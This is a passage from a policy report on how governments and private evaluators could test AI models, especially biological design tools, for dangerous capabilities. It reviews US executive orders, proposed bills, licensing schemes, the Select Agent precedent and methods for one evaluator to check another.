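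CAISI relies on voluntary agreements with companies. Under the earliest ones, Anthropic and OpenAI gave NIST access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that those agreements did not provide for public reporting on the tests or include every leading company. CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Google DeepMind makes biological tools such as AlphaFold as well as chatbots, but AI Law Wiki's *CAISI Agreements Expand to Google, Microsoft, xAI* (2026) describes the new agreements as covering "frontier AI models". It is unclear whether CAISI could use the agreements to ask for the next AlphaFold.

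Private evaluators negotiate with one developer at a time. According to SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* (2026), evaluators' access varies between developers, companies often define the scope of the testing themselves, and no rule requires companies to act on the findings. The developer may also publish the results itself. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes a test in which Sequitur Research asked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory. The test appears in OpenAI's own report on the model. Such reports make some findings public, but readers can't tell what a company has left out.

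Evaluators can test an open-weight tool without permission, but by then anyone can download it. Withholding a biological tool may not keep it out of other people's hands. Some developers publish a paper about a tool but keep back part of its method, design or data. *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes a test, built by the UK AI Security Institute and SecureBio, of whether AI agents can recreate such tools from limited public information. The institute expects agents to improve at this. If they do, keeping the weights private will give less protection, and the best time to test a worrying tool will be before its developers publish the paper. No public agreement appears to give any evaluator access to university groups' tools before publication.

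### SecureBio's remedies

SecureBio wants the federal government to:

- require an independent biological evaluation of any model that the government buys or deploys, and give some protection from lawsuits to developers who submit their models and deal with the risks found;
- encourage standard tests, so that evaluators can compare scores between models and over time;
- set a national standard that keeps advanced biological capabilities from unverified users by default.

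Virginia is considering a voluntary version of the first idea. A 2026 law directs a state commission to study a system in which expert bodies would check AI products against safety benchmarks and give a seal of approval to those that pass.

SecureBio would probably get more work if the government adopted its plan, but making tests a condition of purchase is a sensible way to influence chatbot companies, which want government customers. This condition would have less influence over a university group that gives its model away. The word "deploys" might help here, because government scientists use many free biological tools. But if the rule applied to those tools, agencies would have to commission many evaluations or stop using harmless tools that nobody had tested. Protection from lawsuits would also mean little to academic developers who don't expect to be sued.

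SecureBio acknowledges that its measures leave policymakers to decide who may declare that a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, what should happen next, and whether some capabilities call for firm limits on access. The US government has recently tried to settle the first two questions for hacking.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. As set out in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), the review works like this:

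1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency develop a classified benchmark for "advanced cyber capabilities" and set a threshold.
2. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building crosses the threshold.
3. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials. A model that crosses the threshold is a "covered frontier model".
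4. The developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to help protect critical infrastructure.

Developers take part voluntarily. The order also states that nothing in this section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new AI models.

The order tells agencies to measure only cyber capabilities and doesn't mention biology. It names neither the Department of Energy nor the health department among the agencies responsible. Officials finished the details in August, and *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reported that the tests would measure hacking. A protein-design model can't break into a computer network, so a hacking benchmark would never identify it as dangerous.

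The government's unpublished framework for carrying out the order may be slightly broader. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. Officials could perhaps decide that a model's biological abilities are a national security risk, but the order gives them no biological test for deciding this. Theo Bearman, an expert quoted in Rosen and O'Brien's *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, wants chemical and biological capabilities to count and warns that the government may otherwise not see those risks before they materialise.

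Open-weight models are exempt, as *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported. The exemption suits officials who worry most about the leading American chatbots, but it would be a serious omission in a review of biological tools. *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that officials were considering whether to include open models.

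The 30-day review period was a compromise. A May draft allowed the government up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm. Bearman notes that private evaluators have sometimes struggled to reach firm conclusions in the time companies allowed them. For biology, 30 days would be enough to run ready-made computer tests, since SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 in a week. It would rarely be enough for a new laboratory study, which the Los Alamos researchers said could take weeks to months.

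The NSA's director has a large role in setting the standard and deciding which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises this arrangement because no outside expert could catch an error. A Department of Energy sandbox would have the same weakness if it wrote its own tests, ran them in secret and decided what the scores meant. Bearman also finds no role for independent evaluators in the benchmarking, and doubts that government staff can keep up with new models alone.

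### The export-control order against Anthropic

On 12 June, ten days after the president signed an order that disclaimed licensing, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic's two most advanced AI models off the market. According to SecureBio, officials were concerned that users could get round the safeguards on one of them, Fable, and access its hacking abilities. The department reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from using Fable, and the company shut it off worldwide.

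Anthropic restored access on 1 July. The Commerce Department has lifted its restrictions but can reimpose them. OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 to a limited group for two weeks before a wider launch. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) reports that about 100 organisations had been approved for access and that the government had published no criteria for choosing them.

The government can therefore stop a closed model within hours under existing law, and that power could be valuable if a biological model proved dangerous. But officials used it without a public standard or an established process, so other developers could learn little about how to avoid the same treatment. Company staff may also hesitate to volunteer a model for testing if a worrying result could lead to a sudden shutdown.

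Export controls would work less well on biological tools. US rules generally exempt software and technology that the developer has published, and no order can retrieve copies from people's computers. Before release, an order barring foreign nationals could stop some members of a university group from using their own model, and it would not address the risk of misuse by Americans.

De Mooy accepts that a security review before release is reasonable but wants clearer limits on it. The government would have to choose from a fixed set of outcomes, such as release, release with conditions or a short delay, and give written reasons. Developers could appeal to another authority. If the review deadline passed without a decision, the developer could release the model unless officials invoked a specific legal power to stop it.

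That last rule makes sense for a chatbot, which its developer can still change or withdraw after release. But it could allow an open-weight biological tool to be released, irreversibly, before laboratory tests are finished. A better rule for those tools might allow one extension, but only if early computer tests had found a specific capability of concern.

### Bills that would compel testing

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The bill as introduced would create an evaluation programme, including classified testing, in the Department of Energy, where Moulange and Rose wanted their sandbox. Developers of advanced AI systems would have to take part and, on request, hand over material such as code, training data and model weights. Anyone who released a system without complying would face a fine of at least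 $1 million a day.

The bill would solve much of the access problem for large general-purpose models. It penalises a developer for refusing to take part, but does not itself forbid the release of a model that does badly in testing. The department would report its findings and propose a permanent system of oversight to Congress, which would then have to decide whether a bad result should block a release.

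The bill also wouldn't cover today's biological tools, because it applies only to systems trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Evo 2, one of the largest biological models, took about 2 × 10²⁴, one-fiftieth of that. Even the lower reporting threshold that President Biden's executive order set for biological models, 10²³ operations, covered very few of them. If Congress wants the bill to cover biological tools, it will need to define them by what they can do or by the data they were trained on.

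Other proposals have similar gaps. De Mooy notes that the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which calls for independent audits and security testing, also sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. The Congressional Research Service lists the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act among the bills that would require evaluations before some models are deployed, but that bill targets discrimination. None of these measures would authorize a sandbox to obtain a small, risky protein model from a university.

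### The Select Agent Program as a precedent

The US already controls access to some dangerous pathogens and toxins. Under the Federal Select Agent Program, anyone who wants to possess, use or transfer them must first register with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) or an agency of the Department of Agriculture. *Catching bugs* (Anderson-Samways and Acharya, 2023) examines the programme for lessons about regulating AI.

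Registration works as a licence. The FBI checks people's backgrounds, and federal inspectors visit the laboratory before work can start. They return for a full inspection every three years and visit at least once in between, often unannounced. If the government suspends a registration, the laboratory must immediately stop using the agents concerned.

Officials have used these powers to act on bad findings. From 2003 to 2016 they suspended or revoked the registrations of ten organisations, and about 300 were registered in 2016. From January 2014 to December 2021 the programme received 113 requests to conduct experiments that might need special approval. Twenty of the experiments needed it, and officials refused eight of those. These figures don't measure how many accidents or attacks the programme prevented.

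The programme also keeps its main functions in government. Anderson-Samways and Acharya found no sign that it delegates inspections or the analysis of dangerous agents to outside organisations. The three former CDC officials they interviewed all thought registration worked well, though people who have worked on a programme may judge it kindly. Outside experts could still help. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, suggested learning from countries, such as the UK, that give their inspectors more outside advice.

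This is a reasonable precedent for letting officials decide whether a biological tool needs restrictions while outside specialists advise on the science. It is a weaker precedent for keeping all testing in government, because biology inspectors usually have strong technical knowledge, but Anderson-Samways and Acharya warn that governments have found AI specialists much harder to hire.

The programme is also limited by its reliance on a list of pathogens already known to be dangerous, which can miss new ones that someone might engineer. A list of named AI tools would become outdated even faster, as developers modified old models and released new ones. Canada combines a list with a broader licence. Laboratories there must assess the risks of potentially dangerous pathogen research, including work on engineered pathogens that appear on no list. A law on biological tools could similarly require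 a risk assessment for any tool with certain capabilities.

Speed would be a problem. A researcher at one interviewee's laboratory expected to wait a year for registration, and a biological tool could have several successors in that time. Inspectors can also count pathogen samples and lock them away, whereas anyone can copy a downloaded model without anything going missing. Licensing would therefore have to happen before release, and would work best on the few groups able to build the most capable tools.

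The government could start with conditions on research grants, which wouldn't need a new law as broad as the Select Agent rules. Federal policies on the riskiest pathogen research already work this way, applying only to institutions that receive federal money. A similar condition could require grant recipients to give an approved evaluator access to a high-risk tool before release. It would cover many American universities, but not privately funded companies or foreign developers.

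### The secret framework

The Select Agent rules are public, so a laboratory can find out what it must do and what happens if it doesn't. But the White House has declined to publish any of the framework for carrying out Executive Order 14409, even though the order classifies only the benchmarking process. In Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), an official explained that the government didn't have to "broadcast" something to everyone just because it was unclassified.

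There is a good reason to keep some details of the testing secret. Detailed benchmarks for offensive hacking could help attackers evaluate and improve their own systems, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The same would be true of a detailed test for designing pathogens. But this doesn't explain why the government must also hide how long a review lasts, which kinds of capability trigger it or how a developer can challenge the outcome.

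On 9 September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 27 other organisations asked President Trump to release the framework. The signatories ranged from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the left-leaning Center for American Progress. They accepted that there might be legitimate reasons to withhold some portions, but wanted to see the standards, requirements, structure and operational details. They argued that sharing it only with the largest companies would disadvantage smaller and open-source developers. They also wanted Congress to have full access while it wrote its own rules.

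Protect Democracy, a non-profit organisation, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued four government offices for it on 1 September, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). Its lawyers complained that officials were applying the framework "in secret, pursuant to unknown legal authorities". The government soon handed over 132 pages, but they showed the framework's contents only "very partly", according to Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026).

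The two sides reached an agreement in September. But the administration later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The framework was still secret in early November, three months after officials finished it.

CAISI may also have become more secretive. In *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, Hsiao (2026) relayed a report that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings on leading models. If that policy extended to biological tools, a university group might never learn that CAISI had found a problem in a model very similar to its own.

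The government has set clearer rules before. De Mooy points out that export rules for encryption long gave public limits, such as the length of a key in bits, while the government kept its assessment methods secret. The public limits let companies work out whether the rules applied to them. For biological tools, an agency could announce that it will review any model that predicts immune escape better than a stated baseline, while keeping its hazardous test data private. De Mooy also wants the government to publish yearly statistics on how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided.

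### What evaluators can safely publish

STREAM, a standard proposed by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, sets out in more detail what a public report should contain. They consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. They wrote the standard for reports on general-purpose models, and the first version covers question-and-answer tests and similar benchmarks for chemical and biological risks. Most of it would also suit a biological tool. The right-hand column below is a rough judgement about such a tool and isn't part of the standard.

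| What STREAM asks a report to include | Safe to publish for a biological tool? |
|---|---|
| The threat and capability that the test concerns | Yes, in general terms |
| Which results would rule the capability in or out | Usually |
| An example test item and response | Only a harmless one |
| The number of items and the scoring method | Yes |
| The exact model version and any active safeguards | Usually |
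| Average or best scores, uncertainty and the number of runs | Often, unless they would show an attacker which tool to choose |
| A human baseline or another comparison | Yes |
| The overall conclusion and any notable disagreements about it | Usually |
| The time allowed for interpreting results before release | Yes |

Several of these details would help readers judge a test without revealing how to misuse the tool. For instance, a low score means little if the tester ran the model once with its safeguards on. STREAM also calls for evaluators to state what evidence would prove their conclusion wrong and whether they wrote this down before the test.

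When a detail is too dangerous to publish, McCaslin and colleagues recommend showing it to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and including a statement from that reviewer in the report. This works well when a company tests its own model, but if a government institute ran the test, the reviewer would need to come from somewhere else, perhaps an allied country's institute or a private group with security clearance.

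STREAM measures how well an evaluator reports a test, and even a badly designed test can be reported fully and honestly. Such a report would make the design flaws easier to find. It would also let a government disclose most of a biological evaluation while keeping hazardous sequences and methods secret.

### Could a secret test look like weapons work?

When a state tests harmful biological capabilities, openness also helps other governments judge why it is doing so. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans countries from developing or keeping biological agents of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". It also bans weapons and equipment designed to use such agents for hostile purposes or in armed conflict. Whether the work is allowed therefore depends largely on its purpose, but the convention has no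 inspectorate to check this, so other governments have to rely on what they can see.

In September 2001 the *New York Times* disclosed three secret American projects that tested the limits of the treaty.

| Project | Agency | What it involved |
|---|---|---|
| Clear Vision | Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) | Building and testing copies of a Soviet bomblet designed to spread germs |
| Bacchus | Defense Threat Reduction Agency | Building a small germ factory from commercially available parts and making a harmless substitute for anthrax |
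| Jefferson | Defense Intelligence Agency | Planning to reproduce a strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had engineered and that might defeat vaccines |

US officials defended all three projects as legal and protective. Testing the bomblet could show how widely a real one would spread germs. Building the factory showed whether terrorists could build one unnoticed. A laboratory can't easily find out whether a vaccine works against a new strain without having that strain. These are serious arguments, since a country that refuses to study a threat may be unable to defend against it.

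Critics thought the bomblet was the hardest project to justify, because the treaty's ban on weapons doesn't repeat the exception for protective work. They also asked how the US would have reacted if it had discovered the same projects in a rival country. Even if the projects were lawful, the secrecy made them look worse. The US had left them out of the yearly biodefence declarations that members exchange to build trust. The Bush administration had also rejected a draft agreement on inspections only weeks before the news broke.

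Most work in an AI sandbox would be much easier to defend. Running a protein model on a computer doesn't produce a biological agent, and the convention has no provisions specific to software. A test with a harmless enzyme shouldn't worry anyone. Suspicion would be more reasonable if a government used AI to design a more transmissible virus, classified the design and then made the virus to see whether it worked.

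Moulange and Rose's proposal could add to that suspicion because it includes intelligence funding and links to the Department of Defense. Both are consistent with protective work, but a foreign analyst might see a weapons laboratory and an intelligence service studying how AI could improve pathogens. Arms-control specialists raised similar concerns about Homeland Security's high-containment laboratory in Maryland while the department was planning it.

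Hiring a private organisation wouldn't remove the problem. Battelle, the private organisation that runs Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, did the Clear Vision work for the CIA. The convention also requires each country to prevent banned activity on its territory, whoever carries it out. An independent group that publishes most of its methods would probably attract less suspicion than a secret state programme, but a government contract with strict secrecy terms would reduce that advantage.

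A government could lower the risk of misunderstanding by including the sandbox in its yearly declarations, using safe proxies wherever possible and having treaty lawyers from outside the programme review any laboratory work. It could also invite scientists from allied countries to observe. These steps wouldn't stop accusations made in bad faith. In 2022 Russia accused the US of weapons work in Ukrainian laboratories, although information about American support for them had been public for years. The UN Security Council declined to open the investigation Russia wanted. A government with a secret sandbox would have less evidence to defend itself with, especially if its staff had made a dangerous design in a laboratory when a harmless proxy would have been enough.

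## How could public and private evaluators divide the work?

Nearly everyone wants both the government and private groups to have a role in testing. Even Moulange and Rose's government sandbox would bring in outside experts, and most plans for private auditors have the government set the standards. A few tests need classified weapons information, so only organisations with security clearance can run them. But many useful tests would use hazardous but unclassified material, and there are several reasonable ways to divide that work.

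### Four ways to develop a test

*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, an Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative paper by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, describes four approaches to developing a test. Development includes choosing the threat, writing the tasks and deciding how to score them. Someone else may run the finished test, but whoever interprets the results often needs to know how it was made.

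| Approach | Advantages | Drawbacks | Existing example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A government institute develops the test | Security, independence, access to classified information | Expensive; does little to help other evaluators develop | NNSA's nuclear tests of Claude |
| The government and hired experts develop it together | Specialist knowledge, with access to classified information | Expensive; takes time to coordinate | DualChem, by CAISI and Scale AI |
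| A third party develops it with a grant | Freedom to experiment; several groups can repeat the work | Less oversight and public accountability | RAND's study of AI agents |
| The AI company develops it | Expertise at low cost | Conflict of interest; less oversight | Evo 2's developers adapting ProteinGym |

Thurnherr and colleagues, who wrote mainly about general-purpose models, suggest that governments might require AI companies to develop some tests themselves. Such a requirement would make little sense for a university group with four members and a small grant, which has the expertise listed in the last row of the table but not the money. The paper's 15 authors include staff from SecureBio, a private evaluator, and UK AISI, a public one.

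### Sorting the candidates

The paper's abstract promises nine criteria for choosing who should develop a test, but the paper defines eight:

- how much specialist knowledge of the risk the test requires;
- how sensitive the information is, and whether the work needs security clearance;
- how urgent the test is;
- how well the candidate's incentives match the public's interest in preventing harm;
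- how much access to the model the work requires;
- how much the test costs to develop;
- how much technical skill the method requires;
- how easily someone else can verify that the finished test works.

Officials would first use these criteria to rule out anyone who lacks the necessary knowledge, clearance, access or money. They would then ask which remaining candidates could produce a good test fastest, and which are independent enough given how serious the risk is. If a candidate has a conflict of interest, they would also ask whether a public body could detect a bad test and how long that would take, because a conflict matters less when others can easily check the work.

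Thurnherr and colleagues apply the method to two biological tests. One measures whether a model gives detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons, and requires deep access to the model and possibly classified information. Thurnherr and colleagues would have government bodies develop this test. The other is a study of whether unclassified information from an AI model helps people complete relevant tasks. They favor funding several third parties to develop it, and perhaps requiring AI companies to develop tests too.

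They assume that the second kind of study would be fairly cheap, but the researchers in the Los Alamos study described such work as expensive. An official who relied on the lower estimate might give the job to a group that couldn't afford to finish it.

### Three tests of biological capability

The method works better for some tests than for others. The three below are invented, and the entries in the table are rough judgements.

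| | Public quiz on general biology | Restricted test of a genome model | Laboratory study using classified threat information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge needed | Ordinary biology | Virology and machine learning | Biological weapons and laboratory work |
| Sensitivity | None | Hazardous but unclassified | Classified |
| Model access | Ordinary use | Weights, for further training | A copy on secure computers |
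| Cost | Low | Moderate | High |
| Who could verify it | Anyone | A few trusted groups | Cleared staff only |
| Deciding criterion | Ease of verification | No single one | Security clearance |
| Suggested developer | A third party or the AI company | Unclear | The government |

The quiz might consist of 300 textbook questions, published with their answers. Almost any evaluator could write it. An AI company would have a reason to make it easy, but readers could see the questions and run the quiz themselves, so the government doesn't need to spend its experts' time on it. However, developers may train models on the published answers. The quiz would also suit an AI agent that operates biological tools but not a model that reads only DNA.

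For the second test, suppose an evaluator has unpublished measurements of how mutations affect a worrying trait in a virus. The evaluator checks whether an open-weight genome model can predict them, both as released and after further training. No one needs clearance or the developer's permission, so a national laboratory, SecureBio and a university virology group might all be able to run this test. SecureBio or the university group would probably be faster, but the laboratory would probably have better security and fewer ties to the developer. Only the few people with access to the data could check the result.

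Thurnherr and colleagues acknowledge that their framework isn't detailed enough to make every decision. They don't say how much weight each criterion should have, so officials can't use it alone to choose between these candidates. An official who expected similar models to appear within weeks could reasonably choose SecureBio, while one more worried about a leak could choose the laboratory. Joint development is probably the best compromise. A government body could store the measurements, and outside virologists and machine-learning specialists could design the test.

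The third test might begin with an intelligence report that a foreign weapons programme is stuck on a particular problem. To find out whether a biological tool would solve it, the evaluator plans a laboratory study with a harmless substitute. The need for security clearance rules out nearly every private and academic group. Thurnherr and colleagues note that some people in private industry hold clearances, but that large-scale private work with classified material is difficult, and impossible for the most sensitive material in some areas.

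The method therefore favors the government, but it doesn't determine which part of government should do the study or whether a contractor-run laboratory such as Pacific Northwest counts as public for this purpose. It also assumes that the study should be done. Because other countries might mistake the work for weapons research, officials should first consider whether a computer test would provide enough information.

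Officials could also divide a single test into parts. For example, cleared staff could choose the capability to test and the score that should cause concern, while a university group builds a harmless proxy task without learning why the government wants it. Only the cleared staff would need classified information. Similarly, NNSA gave Anthropic a list of warning signs without revealing the weapons knowledge behind it.

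### The European Union's contract

The European Commission already pays outside groups to develop biological tests for it. Its AI Office helps enforce the EU's AI Act, which covers general-purpose models. MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025) reports that in May 2025 the Commission invited bids for €9 million of technical help with assessing these models, divided into six lots. *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M* values the lot on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks at €1.8 million, about a fifth of the total.

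A group led by FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, won that lot. SecureBio (2026) lists itself, SaferAI, GovAI and Nemesys Insights among the other members. The group will supply threat models, benchmarks and assessments of leading AI models, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*. It will also hold workshops with the AI Office to agree on risk scenarios and thresholds, so officials will help decide what counts as dangerous.

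The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* tender notice requires new evaluation tools that are "private to the Commission". SecureBio normally keeps its tests and licenses them to AI companies, but under this tender the Commission will keep what the contractors make. This should stop a contractor from selling the same test to a developer whose model the Commission plans to assess. However, the contractors will still know what is in the tests, and SecureBio has AI companies as clients, so the arrangement still depends on confidentiality rules and on the contractors following them.

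The contractors provide evidence, and the European Commission, a public authority, decides what to do with it. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, it can ask a company to reduce a risk or restrict a model's availability, as it explains in the notice. CAISI can hire the same kind of experts but has no comparable power.

This is a useful template for biological tools, but the contract will probably cover few of them, because it is for assessing general-purpose models. The money also has to cover chemical, radiological and nuclear risks. SecureBio announced the award nine months after bidding opened, so hiring outside experts isn't necessarily quick.

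### Would government testing be faster?

In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a US system in which CAISI would test the most capable models and certify private organisations to carry out further assessments. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) asks why the government should build a private industry for this purpose. The US already uses private assessors to check the security of cloud services through its FedRAMP programme. Khan argues that using private assessors makes sense when there are too many assessments for the government to do itself. However, only about five companies develop the leading general-purpose models.

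Khan thinks government testing could be quicker to set up and easier to keep independent because there are so few companies. It would avoid the conflict of interest when a company pays its own assessor, and would keep the work close to the classified information that only the government has. Khan accepts that a mix of public and private testing may make sense as the number of models grows.

This argument only partly applies to biological tools. More than a thousand exist, far too many for one government team to test. Testing only the 13 that the Global Risk Index rated highest would be more manageable, but a single test wouldn't work for all of them, as it could for 13 chatbots.

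The point about independence is also weaker, because university groups rarely pay anyone to assess their tools. Khan's point about classified information still applies, but only to the few tests that use such information.

Government testing will be faster only if the government has enough staff. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* warns that people able to test advanced models are scarce and increasingly work in the private sector. Khan criticises OpenAI's plan to let companies release a model if CAISI missed its deadline, because the requirement would be weakest when CAISI had the most work. Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead, which would be especially important for open-weight biological tools.

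### Should private evaluators need a licence?

The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* makes a detailed case for licensed private auditors. It draws on a proposal by the economist Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The government would define the safety results it wanted, and licensed firms would work out how to achieve them. AI developers would have to buy the firms' services, and this guaranteed demand should attract investment in testing.

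The Belfer Center prefers this to direct government regulation because Congress is slow and the necessary experts are scarce and expensive. An underfunded agency could come to depend on the companies it regulated. But private auditors could also become dependent on those companies, or merge until little competition remained. The Belfer Center compares this danger to the failures of credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Its main remedy is for developers to fund the system without choosing their auditors or paying them directly, much like the reformed audits in Gujarat.

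The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House in July, also includes licensing. A draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which Politico published in October, would not require evaluators to have a licence.

| | Belfer Center | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's leaked draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves evaluators | The government, through a licence | The Commerce Department, through a licence | Evaluators certify themselves and register with the department |
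| Who hires them | Not the developer | The developer | The developer, whose payment can't depend on the result |
| What happens when they find a serious risk | They can impose requirements and fines | They must report an imminent risk within 72 hours, and the department can suspend the model | They must report an imminent risk within 72 hours, and the department can ask a court to block the model |

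Under the FRONTIER Act, an evaluator applying for a licence would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit a plan for its assessments. It could lose the licence if models it had verified were inadequately protected, but it would have a defence if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer ignored. This would give evaluators a reason to report problems even when a client doesn't want to hear about them. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Government Accountability Office would also report every year on evaluators' independence.

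Fathom, a group that advocates independent verification, likes that the bill doesn't fix one testing method in law. Competing evaluators could improve their methods, and the government could remove evaluators whose work was poor. But a government office would have to judge the applicants, and *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* criticises the bill for doing so little to establish that office. A small office with few biologists might license a weak evaluator or take a long time to approve a good one. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending in a House committee.

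The best argument for not requiring a licence is that evaluators could start immediately. Officials also couldn't silence an evaluator by revoking its licence. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) describes the draft as a company's attempt to protect itself after a "capricious executive branch" targeted it. Given the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, the concern about political pressure is reasonable.

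Even so, the draft does too little to ensure good testing. Hashim quotes Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, who expects auditors to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Something close to this happened in Gujarat before the reforms. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, had called for a "qualified independent evaluator", but under the draft no one would check an evaluator's qualifications. Hashim adds that the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators.

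Anthropic is revising the draft and plans to rewrite its wording on overriding state laws, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, also said that the draft left out some of what Anthropic ultimately wanted, in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

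Voluntary accreditation falls between these two positions. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that public bodies could endorse good evaluators without barring others from the work. Accreditation may suit biological tools better than a general licence, because few groups can test them and strict licensing could exclude some of the best academic specialists. A licence would still make sense for anyone who wanted to store hazardous test data. Thurnherr and colleagues also suggest that government institutes could negotiate with AI companies for access on behalf of outside evaluators, who would then depend less on the companies' goodwill.

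Neither bill would do much about specialised biological tools. The FRONTIER Act covers only models designed for general output and trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and officials could raise that threshold but not lower it. Anthropic's June proposal had a lower threshold of 10²⁵ operations, according to Quartz (2026), but Evo 2 used about a fifth of that. The proposal also applied only to companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending, which would exclude every ordinary university laboratory.

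### Separating the test from the decision

A memo in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* proposes a division of work within the public system. It is about Executive Order 14409, the voluntary federal review of models' hacking abilities, but the same division could be useful for biology. It would work as follows:

1. Government agencies write the classified tests and set the thresholds.
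2. A developer volunteers a model, and the Department of Defense assigns it to a federally funded research centre.
3. The centre tests the model in an isolated environment and keeps full records.
4. The centre reports whether the model exceeds each threshold, falls below it or can't be classified either way.
5. The director of the National Security Agency makes the final decision.

The "undetermined" option in the fourth step would be particularly useful for biological tools, because a computer test often can't show whether a design would work in a laboratory. The centre could then ask for more evidence instead of guessing.

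The memo suggests centres that specialise in computing and security. For biology, the obvious candidates are the national laboratories, most of which are also federally funded research centres. A laboratory could test a tool, and CAISI could decide whether the result was serious enough to act on. An official who rejected the laboratory's finding would then be contradicting a written record. But this arrangement would protect less against political pressure than a fully independent evaluator would, because the laboratory and CAISI would both depend on the same administration.

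The Federation of American Scientists roughly estimates that testing AI hacking abilities would cost $30–75 million in the first year and $20–50 million a year after that. Even the lowest of these figures is twice the $10 million a year that Moulange and Rose wanted for their sandbox. The estimate can't be applied directly to biology, but it suggests that $10 million would go much further in an existing laboratory than in a new one.

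The memo also recommends that NIST publish criteria for the "trusted partners" who receive advanced models early. It cites a federal cybersecurity partnership, set up in 2021, that never published clear membership rules. Large technology companies dominated its first group of members, and the responsible agency's own advisers later asked for more openness about how to join. A biological testing programme would also have to decide which outside groups could see restricted data. Published requirements for security, expertise and financial independence would give a small university group a fair chance to qualify.

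### How one evaluator could check another

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes three ways outside evaluators can help: confirming a developer's work, testing the model by a different method to see whether the conclusions hold up, and supplementing the developer's team with extra skills and staff. The Forum presents outside assessment as an addition to developers' own testing, but the same functions would be useful if a government laboratory did the first test and a private group checked it.

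| Type of check | What the second evaluator does | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Replication | Repeats the test on the same model version | A flaw in the test's design |
| Review of methods | Asks whether the test measures the right capability | Mistakes made while running it |
| Review of reasoning | Checks whether the evidence supports the conclusion | Problems absent from the documents |
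| Independent assessment | Tests the capability in its own way | Risks that its own method doesn't cover |
| Adversarial testing | Tries to get around the safeguards | Attacks that the team doesn't think of |

Protein activity is a poor proxy for immune escape, for example, but a second team that repeated the test wouldn't discover this because it would get the same misleading score. A virologist reviewing the methods would probably question the proxy, and a team that measured immune escape directly could show that the proxy was misleading.

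The second evaluator should use a different method so that the two are less likely to make the same mistakes. If each evaluator misses a dangerous capability 20% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss it only 4% of the time. But if half of each evaluator's misses come from a faulty proxy that they share, both will miss it about 11% of the time, even if the rest of their mistakes are unrelated.

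Replication is still a cheap way to find programming errors in tests of open-weight tools. The Frontier Model Forum says that evaluators usually replicate only results that are surprising, important for safety or close to a threshold. A programme testing the 13 highest-risk tools could do the same and spend the rest of its checking budget on independent methods.

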